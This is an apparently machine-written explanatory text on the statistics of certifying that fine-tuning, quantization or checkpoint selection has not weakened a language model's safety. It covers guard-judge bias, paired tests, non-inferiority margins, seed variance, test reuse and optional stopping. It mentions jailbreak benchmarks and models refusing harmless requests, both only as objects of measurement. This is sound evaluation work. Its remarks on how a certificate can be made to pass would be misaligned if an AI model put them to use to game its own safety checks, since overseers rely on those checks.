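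In the multilingual experiment described earlier, Nikkumbh and colleagues tested whether a guard, a judge built as a safety classifier, can be trusted to measure the difference between a model's safety before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global with three random seeds and registered their main predictions in advance, although they already knew the result for the first seed. The test had 291 "prompt families", each a direct harmful request in English, Korean, Chinese and Swahili. The guard, Qwen3Guard, labelled each answer safe, controversial or unsafe, and the researchers counted both controversial and unsafe answers as flagged.

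The share of Korean answers that the guard flagged rose from 5.2 to 17.9 percent, averaged over the three seeds. The 95 percent interval for this rise was 8.9 to 16.7 points, which accounts for the choice of prompts but not for differences between training runs. The flagged share rose by 4.4 points in Chinese, and the guard detected no change in Swahili.

Four people then read Korean answers from one of the three runs without being told which model wrote them. The first was one of the researchers, and the other three were native speakers from outside the team.

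| Reader | Prompts | Unsafe according to the reader, before and after | Flagged by the guard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, first sheet | 94 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 11 |
| Researcher, second sheet | 145 | 5 and 11 | 6 and 18 |
| Second reader | 225 | 11 and 28 | 13 and 54 |
| Third reader | 150 | 26 and 52 | 12 and 53 |
| Fourth reader | 150 | 12 and 39 | 12 and 53 |

The researcher's sheets did not show a statistically detectable rise, but all three outside readers' sheets did. Their sheets over-represented prompts on which the guard's verdict had changed, so the counts need weighting. After weighting, the outside readers' sheets gave rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points, against 14.1 for the guard in the same run. Dividing the readers' figures by the guard's gives the estimate of 40 to 75 percent.

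The researcher's two sheets suggest why the guard overstated the rise. Among answers the researcher considered safe, the guard flagged 4 of 245 from the original model and 15 of 224 from the fine-tuned one. If the researcher's labels are correct, the guard's false positive rate rose from 1.6 to 6.7 percent. That increase would add about five points to the flagged rate even if fine-tuning had made no answer more harmful.

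A check on harmless prompts supports the same conclusion. The guard flagged 5.6 percent of the original model's Korean answers to them and 11.1 percent of the fine-tuned model's. If the whole 5.5-point rise came from the guard's reaction to the new answers, subtracting it would reduce the 12.7-point rise on attack prompts to 7.2 points. This adjustment is rough because the harmless prompts were written to look dangerous and nobody read the answers to them. The experiment also doesn't show what the guard reacted to, since the fine-tuned model refused less often and far fewer of its Korean answers reached the length limit.

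The human labels were uncertain too. On a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1, the share of Korean answers that the guard flagged rose from 19.2 to 40.3 percent. Two readers also found a rise, but two did not. The researcher marked 57 of 100 answers unsafe, while the others marked 20 to 29. Nikkumbh and colleagues call the rise on Granite likely but not established.

The guard's errors could also affect how well a fix appears to work. Adding 47 of the original model's own refusals to the training data, with five copies of each, brought Tiny Aya's Korean flagged rate down to 6.2 percent in the two runs used for the comparison. But the model then refused about 15 percent of safe English prompts, up from 9.6 percent. Nobody read the repaired model's answers, and Nikkumbh and colleagues note that the guard may simply favour explicit refusals.

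Changes in a judge's errors can also hide a real difference. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through a case in which a new system passes 65 percent of tasks and the old one 63 percent. If the judge is three points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new system, the 2-point improvement appears as a decline of 0.25 points. Adding test tasks would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. Epidemiologists have studied the problem since the 1950s as differential misclassification, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies their reasoning to judges. The bias depends on how the judge's errors differ between the two conditions, so its overall accuracy is not enough to show whether a comparison is sound.

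Using a judge from the same family as the fine-tuned model adds another risk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own family, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. It recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model it grades.

The company should therefore have people label answers from both the base model and the fine-tuned one, in every language it serves, without telling them which model wrote each answer. It should also run the judge on harmless prompts before and after training, as Nikkumbh and colleagues advise. But with only 300 test prompts, it can have people read every answer. The second reader in the Korean experiment marked 640 answers in at most 72 to 101 minutes. At that pace, 300 similar answers would take less than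 an hour.

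## Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

Once people have labelled answers from both models, the company can check whether fine-tuning made the assistant less safe. Attack prompts suit this comparison because a rise in the failure rate is a sign that the safety training has weakened, even though the rate itself is hard to convert into failures per day. Suppose the company's 300 prompts are now unrelated attacks, and even the base model fails on a few of them.

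### Why both models should answer the same prompts

Some attacks are harder to resist than others. If each model gets its own random sample, one may fail more often only because it drew the harder attacks. Giving both models the same prompts removes this source of error. The variance of the difference between their results on a prompt is

Var(after) + Var(before) − 2 × Cov(after, before)

so the comparison becomes more precise the more the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. Medical researchers use the same design. Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, describe a study in which each stroke patient gets one ward round by video and one in person on the same day, and the researchers record whether each assessment was correct.

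The settings should match too. Fraser and colleagues note that benchmark papers have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0, so the company should run the base model itself instead of relying on a published figure. Even identical settings do not guarantee identical answers. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran one 7-billion-parameter model twice with random sampling turned off. Only 63 percent of its answers to one set of attacks, and 55 percent to another, were identical in both runs. On the first set, their judge marked 3.9 percent of answers unsafe in one run and 3.0 percent in the other. The company can run the base model twice to see how many differences appear without fine-tuning.

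### Counting the prompts on which the models differ

Suppose the 300 attacks produce these results:

| | Base model fails | Base model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model fails | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned model passes | 2 | 285 | 287 |
| Total | 6 | 294 | 300 |

The failure rate rose from 2 percent to 4.3 percent after fine-tuning. Both models fail four of the 300 prompts and both pass 285, so the rise comes entirely from the 11 discordant pairs. The fine-tuned model alone fails nine of these and the original model alone fails two, which gives a rise of (9 − 2)/300, or 2.3 percentage points.

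If fine-tuning had left the failure rate unchanged, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. With b prompts that fail only after fine-tuning and c that fail only before, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × Σ (from j = 0 to the smaller of b and c) C(b + c, j) / 2^(b + c)

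The exact McNemar test compares the two models using only the prompts that one fails and the other passes. If one model alone fails 9 prompts and the other alone fails 2, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1 + 11 + 55)/2,048 = 0.065, which is above the conventional limit of 0.05. If the two counts are equal, the p-value is 1.

If only five answers change between right and wrong after fine-tuning (five discordant pairs), McNemar's exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05. Even if all five change in the same direction, p is 2/32, or 0.0625, while six give 2/64, or 0.031. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) gave seven models the same 100 reading questions per language before and after fine-tuning them on Arabic. With 100 questions, a change of less than six points cannot be significant on this test. A change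 of exactly six points is significant only if no answer changed in the opposite direction, because a split of 7 to 1 gives p = 0.07.

This limit matters most for ordinary messages, where failures are rare. Suppose the base model never fails on customer messages and the fine-tuned model fails on 1 percent of them. A sample of 300 messages would contain six or more new failures only 8 percent of the time, so the company would usually miss a change that causes a hundred extra failures a day. The company would detect a rise of 2 percentage points 56 percent of the time and a rise of 3 percentage points 89 percent of the time.

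The company cares only about a rise, so it could decide in advance to use a one-sided test. This halves the p-value to 0.033 and lowers the minimum from six pairs to five. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a model that trains on tasks it proposes, uses this kind of test to check for improvement and counts each family of related tasks once.

### When the verdict depends on the method

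The exact McNemar test raises fewer false alarms than its 5 percent limit allows, so it also misses more real changes. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and found an average of 2.0 percent and a maximum of 3.7 percent. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent in any of their scenarios, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

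For the company's 9 and 2, mid-p is 0.039 and the usual bell-curve approximation gives 0.035. Both are significant, but the exact test's result is not. The exact test is more likely to miss a real regression, so although its low rate of false alarms makes it the cautious choice in most research, mid-p seems better here, provided the company chooses it before seeing the results.

The bootstrap interval and the exact test can disagree on larger samples too. Latif and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with and without "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. This was not fine-tuning, because the weights stayed the same, but the same statistical methods apply. On 1,626 attacks, switching thinking on raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of unsafe answers by 1.72 points. A bootstrap that resampled prompts, keeping both answers together, gave a 95 percent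 interval of 0.06 to 3.44 points, which excludes zero, but the exact test gave p = 0.0535. These figures imply roughly 196 discordant pairs, about 112 unsafe only with thinking on and 84 unsafe only with it off. Latif and colleagues report both results and treat the rise as not significant.

The definition of a failure mattered more than the choice of test. When Latif and colleagues also counted harmful content in the visible reasoning, the same model's failure rate rose by 5.2 points, with a p-value below one in ten million.

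### "No significant difference" and "no material regression"

Whichever version the company uses, a p-value above 0.05 would not show that fine-tuning was harmless. The standard error of the rise is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

or 1.1 points here. The approximate upper bound on the rise is 2.3 + 1.645 × 1.1, or 4.1 points, so the data are compatible with a failure rate that has tripled from 2 to 6 percent. A company that wanted to report "no significant difference" could guarantee it by testing only five prompts.

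In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an update that lowered a model's average score by 2.2 points when the team would accept a drop of at most 2. They ran the test 20,000 times, using 512 paired examples each time.

| Release the update if | Harmful update released |
|---|---|
| It is not significantly worse than the tolerance | 93% |
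| The observed drop is within the tolerance | 41% |
| The test shows that the true drop is within the tolerance | 2.9% |

Teams use the middle rule in practice. *The Frontier Must Grow* lets a new version's accuracy drop by at most 5 points on the test set of any earlier release, and by at most 2 points on a fixed set of general tasks. These limits apply to observed accuracy, so they don't account for chance in which test items were chosen.

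*Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, is more careful about a small safety test. The test had 80 percent power only for changes of about 11 points or more, and the change in question was about 10, so the study doesn't claim that self-training weakened the model's refusals or that it left them intact. But it also describes 11 points as a bound on the change, which is too strong, because a test with 80 percent power misses a change of that size one time in five. An upper confidence bound would be the right figure to report.

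### Testing against a margin

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new model. The team first sets a margin, δ, which is the smallest rise in the failure rate that it would consider unacceptable. It then assumes that the rise is at least δ and looks for evidence against this. In the simplest version, the model passes if

(observed rise − δ) / standard error < −1.645

which is the same as requiring the upper bound on the rise to be below δ. With a margin of 5 points, the company's model passes. With a margin of 3 points it does not, and the company has failed to show that the model is safe enough relative to the base model.

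The simple version is unreliable when the two models disagree on few prompts, for the same reason that the usual error bars are unreliable when a model has few failures. If the two models agree on every prompt, the standard error is zero and the fine-tuned model passes at any margin. If fine-tuning has added failures on exactly 1 percent of customer messages and fixed none, the model will wrongly pass a 300-message test with a 1-point margin 20 percent of the time.

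Hengelbrock and colleagues describe the standard alternative, a test by Nam with a matching confidence interval by Tango. This method calculates the standard error as if the rise were exactly δ, so the error does not fall to zero when the models agree. For the 300 attacks, Tango's upper bound is 4.5 points instead of 4.1. The method is still an approximation, and if no pairs are discordant, it gives the same slightly lenient result as the Wilson bound.

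The failure rate cannot rise by more than the share of prompts that fail only after fine-tuning, so an exact (Clopper-Pearson) upper bound on that share also bounds the rise. With 9 such prompts in 300, the bound is 5.2 points, which would miss the 5-point margin. This bound is higher than necessary because it ignores the two prompts that improved, but it holds however few prompts change outcome. To show a rise of less than 1 point, the company needs 299 prompts, none of which fails only after fine-tuning.

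Very few discordant pairs can be good evidence that little has changed. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested a way of speeding up a model by letting a smaller one draft its text. Across three pairs of models, only 2 to 4 results out of 953 changed, too few for McNemar's test to reach significance. But even if all four had changed for the worse, the exact upper bound on the rise would be 0.96 percentage points, though about half of the prompts tested general knowledge rather than safety. Kadadekar used a margin of 3 points in either direction, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed. In the other two, the scores with and without the speed-up were identical, and the approximate interval was not valid.

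### Choosing the margin

*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* summarises two principles that medicines regulators use to set a margin. The new treatment should keep a set share of the old one's benefit, typically at least half, and any loss should be small enough for doctors to accept. Regulators apply the narrower of the two resulting margins.

For language models, the first principle alone would be far too lenient. Latif and colleagues found that OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers to 39.0 percent of one set of attacks before its developer's instruction and safety training, and to 3.9 percent afterwards. Keeping half of that improvement would allow a fine-tuned version to fail on 21 percent of the attacks. The company should instead base the margin on how much harm it would accept. If the base model already fails on 0.6 percent of customer messages and the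 threshold is 1 percent, the margin should be no more than 0.4 percentage points.

A wide margin also reduces the number of examples the test needs, so there is a temptation to choose one, as there is in drug trials. The company should therefore fix the margin before testing, as it does the threshold.

Small permitted losses can add up. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment can become the standard for testing the next one. If the company retrains its assistant every month and compares each version with the last at a margin of half a point, the failure rate could rise by 6 points in a year even though every version passes. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends tying the margin to the original trials of the reference drug. The company can do the equivalent by comparing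 every version with the same base model.

A model can also pass because the prompts are too easy. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, warns that a trial that cannot tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one may still appear to show non-inferiority. European regulators therefore suggest adding a placebo group where possible. The company could likewise add a third model it knows is unsafe, such as a version without safety training. If that model passes the same test, the prompts cannot reveal a regression.

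### How many prompts a comparison takes

The number of prompts depends on the rise the company wants to detect, r, and on the share of prompts on which the models will differ, D. For a two-sided test with 80 percent power,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − r²) / r²

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation between the two models' results instead of D.

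| Discordant prompts | To detect a 1-point rise | To detect a 2-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 780 | not possible |
| 2% | 1,560 | 385 |
| 3% | 2,350 | 580 |
| 5% | 3,920 | 970 |

The company does not know D in advance. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026), a paper on comparing models with their compressed versions, proposes committing to a worst-case value for D before the test. The company could base that value on a pilot or an earlier fine-tuning run.

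Kotawala compared paired and unpaired tests using results from five open-weight models on four public benchmarks. Across 40 comparisons, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many examples as a paired one. This ratio is roughly 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results, so with a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of examples needed. For the company's 300 attacks, the ratio is about 1.7.

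A common shortcut can give about half the number of examples needed. Many calculators handle only unpaired comparisons, so a user may multiply their answer by 1 − ρ. Kotawala tried this for two models with accuracies of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3. With three of five tools and formulas, the result was 515 examples, when the correct number is 1,028. Those three use the variance of only one model's score, but the variance of the difference depends on both models' scores.

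Without pairing, comparing models that rarely fail takes many prompts. Kaur calculates that detecting a halving of the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent takes 3,679 prompts for each model, with a one-sided test and 80 percent power. AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect this difference only 23 percent of the time. The paired formula, adjusted for a one-sided test, also gives 3,679 if the two models' failures are unrelated. It gives about 1,230 if the better model fails only on prompts where the other also fails. Even this best case takes about four times as many prompts as the 299 needed to certify one model at 1 percent, and Kaur stresses that a test can be large enough for certification but too small for comparison.

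If fine-tuning leaves the true failure rate unchanged, the company needs about 6.2 × D/δ² prompts for an 80 percent chance of passing the non-inferiority test, where D is the share of prompts on which the two models differ and δ is the margin. With a 1-point margin, that is about 620 prompts if the models differ on 1 percent of them and 1,240 if they differ on 2 percent. Zhang and colleagues tried a stricter and more conservative test on small networks that read handwritten digits, with a margin of 3 points for each digit and only 35 to 37 examples of each. It rejected every candidate, including some that had raised average accuracy from 94.8 percent to about 95.5 percent.

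### When the base model is itself unsafe

A relative test is most useful when the company has good reason to accept the base model's failure rate, for example after a year of safe use. It also helps with attack prompts, for which an absolute threshold is hard to choose. If fine-tuning has not changed how the judge responds, the comparison also cancels part of the judge's error.

A model can be no worse than its base and still be dangerous. Latif and colleagues found that two reasoning models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, gave unsafe answers to between 54 and 58 percent of attacks. A team could fine-tune either one, pass a strict non-inferiority test and release a model that fails on more than half of these attacks. Even a proven improvement may not be enough. When Latif and colleagues retrained a larger model, VibeThinker-3B, to be safer, its rate of unsafe responses fell from 15.4 percent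 to a still substantial 9.9 percent (the 95 percent interval for the reduction was 3.5 to 7.6 points).

The net change can also hide what fine-tuning did. If fine-tuning stops 20 rude answers and causes 20 leaks of customer data, McNemar's test gives p = 1. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports that medical and legal updates and ten public fine-tuned models changed many answers outside their intended subject without changing average accuracy on those other subjects. The company should report b and c separately and have someone read every discordant pair.

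The company should release the assistant only if the upper bound on customer messages is below 1 percent and the assistant passes a non-inferiority test on attacks. Using two tests does not require a stricter error rate for each, because a model that is unacceptable on either count would have to pass the test for that count, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Both results apply only to the exact weights tested. A second training run on the same data with a different random seed may produce a model that behaves differently.

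## Variation between training runs, checkpoints and benchmarks

A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of a LoRA adapter. Fraser and colleagues measured how much a model's safety can depend on the seed. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, separately on 14,624 harmless examples from Dolly and the same number from Alpaca. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the seed, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after each of five passes through the data. This gave 100 checkpoints, and Llama models trained on their own answers added another 50. The models then answered the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and an automatic judge counted how many they fulfilled.

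Training on the original answers made both models substantially more harmful with both datasets, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73 percent of the requests after four passes over Dolly with one seed, and 82 percent with another. Fraser and colleagues found the widest gaps at a temperature of 0.7, where randomness in the answers adds to randomness in training. But if all five models had the same true rate, randomness in the answers alone would have spread their scores over less than 5 percentage points on average. Testing a single checkpoint five times also gave different scores, which generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the base models.

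### A safe model and a safe recipe

Variation between seeds does not affect the company's certificate. The company ships one checkpoint with fixed weights, and 299 clean prompts are equally good evidence about that checkpoint whether its seed was lucky or typical.

A claim about the training recipe (the base model, data and settings) is different. The company would need such a claim if it wanted to retrain every month without testing each new version. Researchers need one to show that one training method is safer than another. If a team trains S models and tests each on n separate random prompts, the variance of the average failure rate is roughly

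σ²/S + p(1 − p)/(S × n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true failure rate between runs. More prompts shrink only the second term. Suppose a recipe produces models that fail on 10 percent of attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs.

| Training runs | Prompts per run | Total answers | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 3.5 points |
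| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 60 | 300 | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 300 | 1,500 | 1.5 points |

Testing five runs on 60 prompts each therefore reveals more about the recipe than testing one run on 3,000. The extra runs can be cheap for a small model. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on Alpaca.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They built several new training sets to improve accuracy and spent weeks comparing recipes. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had measured from changing the data or the recipe. The usual margin of error for a test of 1,000 questions, ±3.4 points, doesn't include this variation between training runs. They calculated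 that detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would take about 11 runs of each, and a 3.2-point difference about 40.

Those figures are for accuracy, and three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. Other behaviour was much more stable. For example, all three models reasoned in Greek. A team therefore can't assume that safety varies between seeds as much as accuracy does.

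Promising that nearly every future run will produce an acceptable model takes even more evidence. Each training run counts as a single trial, so the formula for a clean test applies to runs instead of prompts. After five acceptable models out of five, the upper bound on the share of unacceptable ones is 45 percent. Getting it below 10 percent takes 29 acceptable models in a row, even if the company could tell with certainty which models were acceptable. Testing each new version on 299 prompts is much easier.

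### How long a certificate lasts

A model's certificate covers only the version and settings that the company tested. A model with fixed weights does not degrade with use, but the company needs a new certificate if it retrains the model and may need one if customer traffic changes.

Many teams also quantise a model before release, which means rounding each weight to a coarser scale, often with only 16 possible values (4 bits), so that the model needs less memory. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, answer quality improved or fell by less than 2 points, while the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 points. A team that checked only quality could have released all nine.

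Quantization can also make a model comply with fewer harmful requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three small models on 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around safety training. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of them at full precision and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. At 4 bits it also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The other two models showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts, although one of them was more harmful at 4 bits when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer.

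Kaya then changed the weights at random by the same amount as the rounding had. The average effect was close to zero, which suggests that the change in safety depends on the exact rounding errors. These differ between quantisation tools, so Kaya recommends testing each compressed version against its original.

Rounding to 8 bits seems safer, since no 8-bit version in Kaya's tests changed the compliance rate significantly. But for Llama-3.2-3B on the jailbreak prompts, the 95 percent interval for the change ran from a fall of 3.8 points to a rise of 1.0. A 1-point rise in the failure rate on customer messages would by itself use up the company's allowance. To show that compression adds less than 1 point, the company would need at least 299 paired prompts, as many as for a new certificate. It should therefore compress the model first and test the version it will ship.

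Changing the temperature also calls for a new test, because its effect is hard to predict. Fraser and colleagues found that a higher temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. In *The Instability of Safety*, refusals were least consistent at a temperature of one, but the models also fully complied least often at that setting. A model that answers individual prompts inconsistently therefore does not necessarily fail more often.

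A certificate also covers only one answer per message, but a user who gets a refusal can ask again. In the same experiment, 454 combinations of prompt and model produced full compliance at least once in 20 attempts. For 69 percent of these, the expected number of attempts needed to get a compliant answer was at most five.

### When the benchmark or the judge changes the verdict

Even the verdict on a single model can depend on how the team measures safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings for each combination. They tested the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts: 440 from SORRY-Bench, 700 and 500 from two BeaverTails sets, and 200 from XSTest.

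After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was much less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench, but more harmful on the 500 BeaverTails prompts, which the researchers had selected for clearly harmful intent. Both results can be correct, because the failure rate depends on the population of prompts. A team that used only one of these sets could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from a team that used the other, and a larger sample from the same set would not have resolved the disagreement.

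The choice of judge can also reverse a trend. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to label harmful answers and SORRY-Bench's own judge to label answers that complied with the request. These measures differ because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe advice. In some Llama-1B runs, the harmfulness rate fell between the first and fifth passes through the data while the compliance rate rose.

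Some models had learned to answer everything in the format of their training data. One model trained on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe. It also labelled as unsafe many one-letter answers from a Qwen-4B model trained on multiple-choice questions. It flagged 48.7 percent of answers from the most accurate version of that model, up from 27.0 percent before training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard was labelling a loss of capability as a loss of safety.

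They recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and incoherent answers tend to have high perplexity. The company could also find this problem by reading a few dozen answers, in addition to checking the guard against human labels.

A judge model can also give different labels to identical answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer five times to each of 154 prompts at temperature zero. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled those answers inconsistently for nine of the prompts.

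These experiments also give no reliable rule for choosing the safest checkpoint. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed high with further passes through the data, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it generally rose at first and then fell. Vishnubhotla's group used a learning rate ten times as high, so the model's weights changed faster, and their data and judges were also different. A team therefore has to test its own checkpoints, which creates a new statistical problem.

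### Picking the best of ten checkpoints

Suppose the company saves ten checkpoints that each fail on exactly 1 percent of messages. It tests each one on 299 fresh prompts and will release any that passes them all. A single checkpoint has a 4.95 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0495)^10 = 0.40

The company intended to accept a 5 percent risk of false certification, but its real risk is 40 percent.

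Picking the best score also makes the model look safer than it is. On average, each of these checkpoints would fail three times on 300 prompts, but the best of the ten would fail only about 0.7 times. The company would see a failure rate of 0.24 percent when the true rate was 1 percent.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues made the same kind of selection in a comparison that included SafeLoRA, a version of LoRA that adjusts the trained weights to preserve safety. For one of their summaries, they picked the least harmful of 20 SafeLoRA checkpoints and reported the same score they had used to pick it. With Llama-8B trained on science questions, that score was 3.29 percent, against 3.62 percent for ordinary LoRA. If all 20 checkpoints had the same true rate, luck could make the best one look up to about 0.8 points safer on average, which is more than the 0.33-point difference between the two methods.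 Many of SafeLoRA's other improvements were much larger.

The company can avoid the problem by choosing a checkpoint on other evidence, such as how well it answers support questions or its safety results on different prompts, and then testing it once on 299 fresh prompts. Or it can test all ten at a stricter level. Dividing the 5 percent risk equally gives 0.5 percent for each checkpoint, so each must answer 528 prompts without a failure (ln 0.005 / ln 0.99, rounded up). All ten can answer the same prompts, because their risks add up to at most 5 percent however similar the models are.

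| Plan | Answers to label | Chance of certifying any, if all ten fail on 1% | Chance of certifying any, if all ten fail on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all ten, 299 fresh prompts each | 2,990 | 40% | almost 100% |
| Choose one, then test it on 299 fresh prompts | 299 | 5% | 74% |
| Test all ten on the same 528 prompts | 5,280 | at most 5% | at least 59% |

Testing one chosen checkpoint takes much less labelling. But if that checkpoint fails and the company tests the next one on another 299 prompts, the risk of false certification starts to climb towards 40 percent again. The company should set the maximum number of attempts in advance and divide the 5 percent risk among them. For two attempts, each test would need 368 clean prompts.

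### Using the same prompts for the next version

Suppose the first version of the assistant fails on three of 299 prompts. The engineers add those three prompts, with good answers, to the training data, and the second version passes all 299. If training fixed only those three prompts, the second version was certain to pass the test even though it still fails on about 1 percent of customer messages. The upper bound on the failure rate is no longer valid because the engineers used the test prompts to build the model. The old prompts are still useful for checking that past failures do not return.

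A team can safely reuse a test set if its engineers learn only whether each version passed and stop at the first one that does. Until then, they learn only that each version failed, so they cannot tailor the next one to the test prompts. Up to ten versions could then share one set of 528 prompts with a total risk of at most 5 percent of wrongly passing one. This guarantee ends once an engineer reads the failed answers, although reading them is the best way to learn what needs fixing.

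The company receives 10,000 new messages a day, so it can draw fresh prompts for each version and pay only for the labelling. But each new version is another chance to certify a model that isn't safe enough. If the company tests a new version on 299 fresh prompts every month, and all twelve versions fail on 1 percent of messages, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will pass without a single failure. To keep the risk for the whole year at 5 percent, each version would have to pass 546 prompts without a failure.

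### Why small tests exaggerate the regressions they find

Selection also distorts comparisons between the base model and the fine-tuned one. A small test misses most real regressions, and those it detects tend to look too large. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two measures of the problem. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction.

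Suppose the base model and the fine-tuned model answer the same 300 attacks, and on about 3 percent of them one model fails and the other does not. The standard error of the estimated rise in the failure rate is then about 1 point, so an observed rise must be at least about 2 points to be significant. If the true rise is 1 point, the test can detect it only by overestimating it by a factor of about two or more. The table uses the normal approximation.

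| True rise | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant result | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 5% | 2.3 points | 28% |
| 0.5 points | 8% | 2.4 points | 9% |
| 1 point | 17% | 2.5 points | 1% |
| 2.8 points | 80% | 3.1 points | almost none |

For a true rise of 0.2 points, significant results exaggerate the change by a factor of about 12, and more than a quarter of them are in the wrong direction, making the model look safer after fine-tuning. Only about 1.5 percent of all tests would give such a wrong-direction result. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50 percent, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below 10 percent.

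An exaggerated estimate can also make a useless fix look effective. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the failure rate by 1 point, but the company's test measures a rise of 2.5 points. The company then changes its training data and tests the new model on fresh attacks. If the change has no effect, the new test will still show a rise of 1 point on average, and the company may conclude that the change removed more than half of the problem.

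To calculate these errors, a team has to assume a true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the test. The company could use results from earlier fine-tuning runs. Without such evidence, anyone who dislikes a result can assume a tiny true effect and dismiss the finding as exaggerated. In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) says he would not typically use these tools directly, because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. The company can avoid much of the problem by reporting the estimated rise and its interval for every comparison, significant or not. If it finds a regression, it should re-estimate its size on fresh prompts before deciding how serious it is.

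## Stopping early or extending a test

Suppose the company plans the zero-failure test, and the model fails on one of the 299 prompts. Someone points out that the 473-prompt plan allows one failure, so the company tests another 174 prompts, and the model passes them all. Either plan on its own would certify a model with a 1 percent failure rate at most 5 percent of the time. Switching from one to the other after a failure gives such a model two ways to pass:

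0.99^299 + (299 × 0.01 × 0.99^298) × 0.99^174 = 0.050 + 0.150 × 0.174 = 0.076

A model at the threshold, with a 1 percent failure rate, passes all 299 prompts 5.0 percent of the time. It fails exactly one prompt 15.0 percent of the time and then has a 17.4 percent chance of passing the extension, which raises the total risk of false certification to 7.6 percent. The 473-prompt test avoids this increase because it runs the other 174 prompts even when a model passes the first 299. A model at the threshold fails at least two of those 174 about half the time.

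If the company keeps extending the test, to 628 prompts with two failures allowed and then 773 with three, the risk reaches 10.7 percent. With no limit on extensions, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent is certain to pass eventually. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, according to Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. They also cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56 percent of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant, a practice called optional stopping. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated trials of a reading app that had no effect. Checking each trial up to 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave a false positive in 37.6 percent of trials,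 compared with 5.1 percent when checking only once, at the end.

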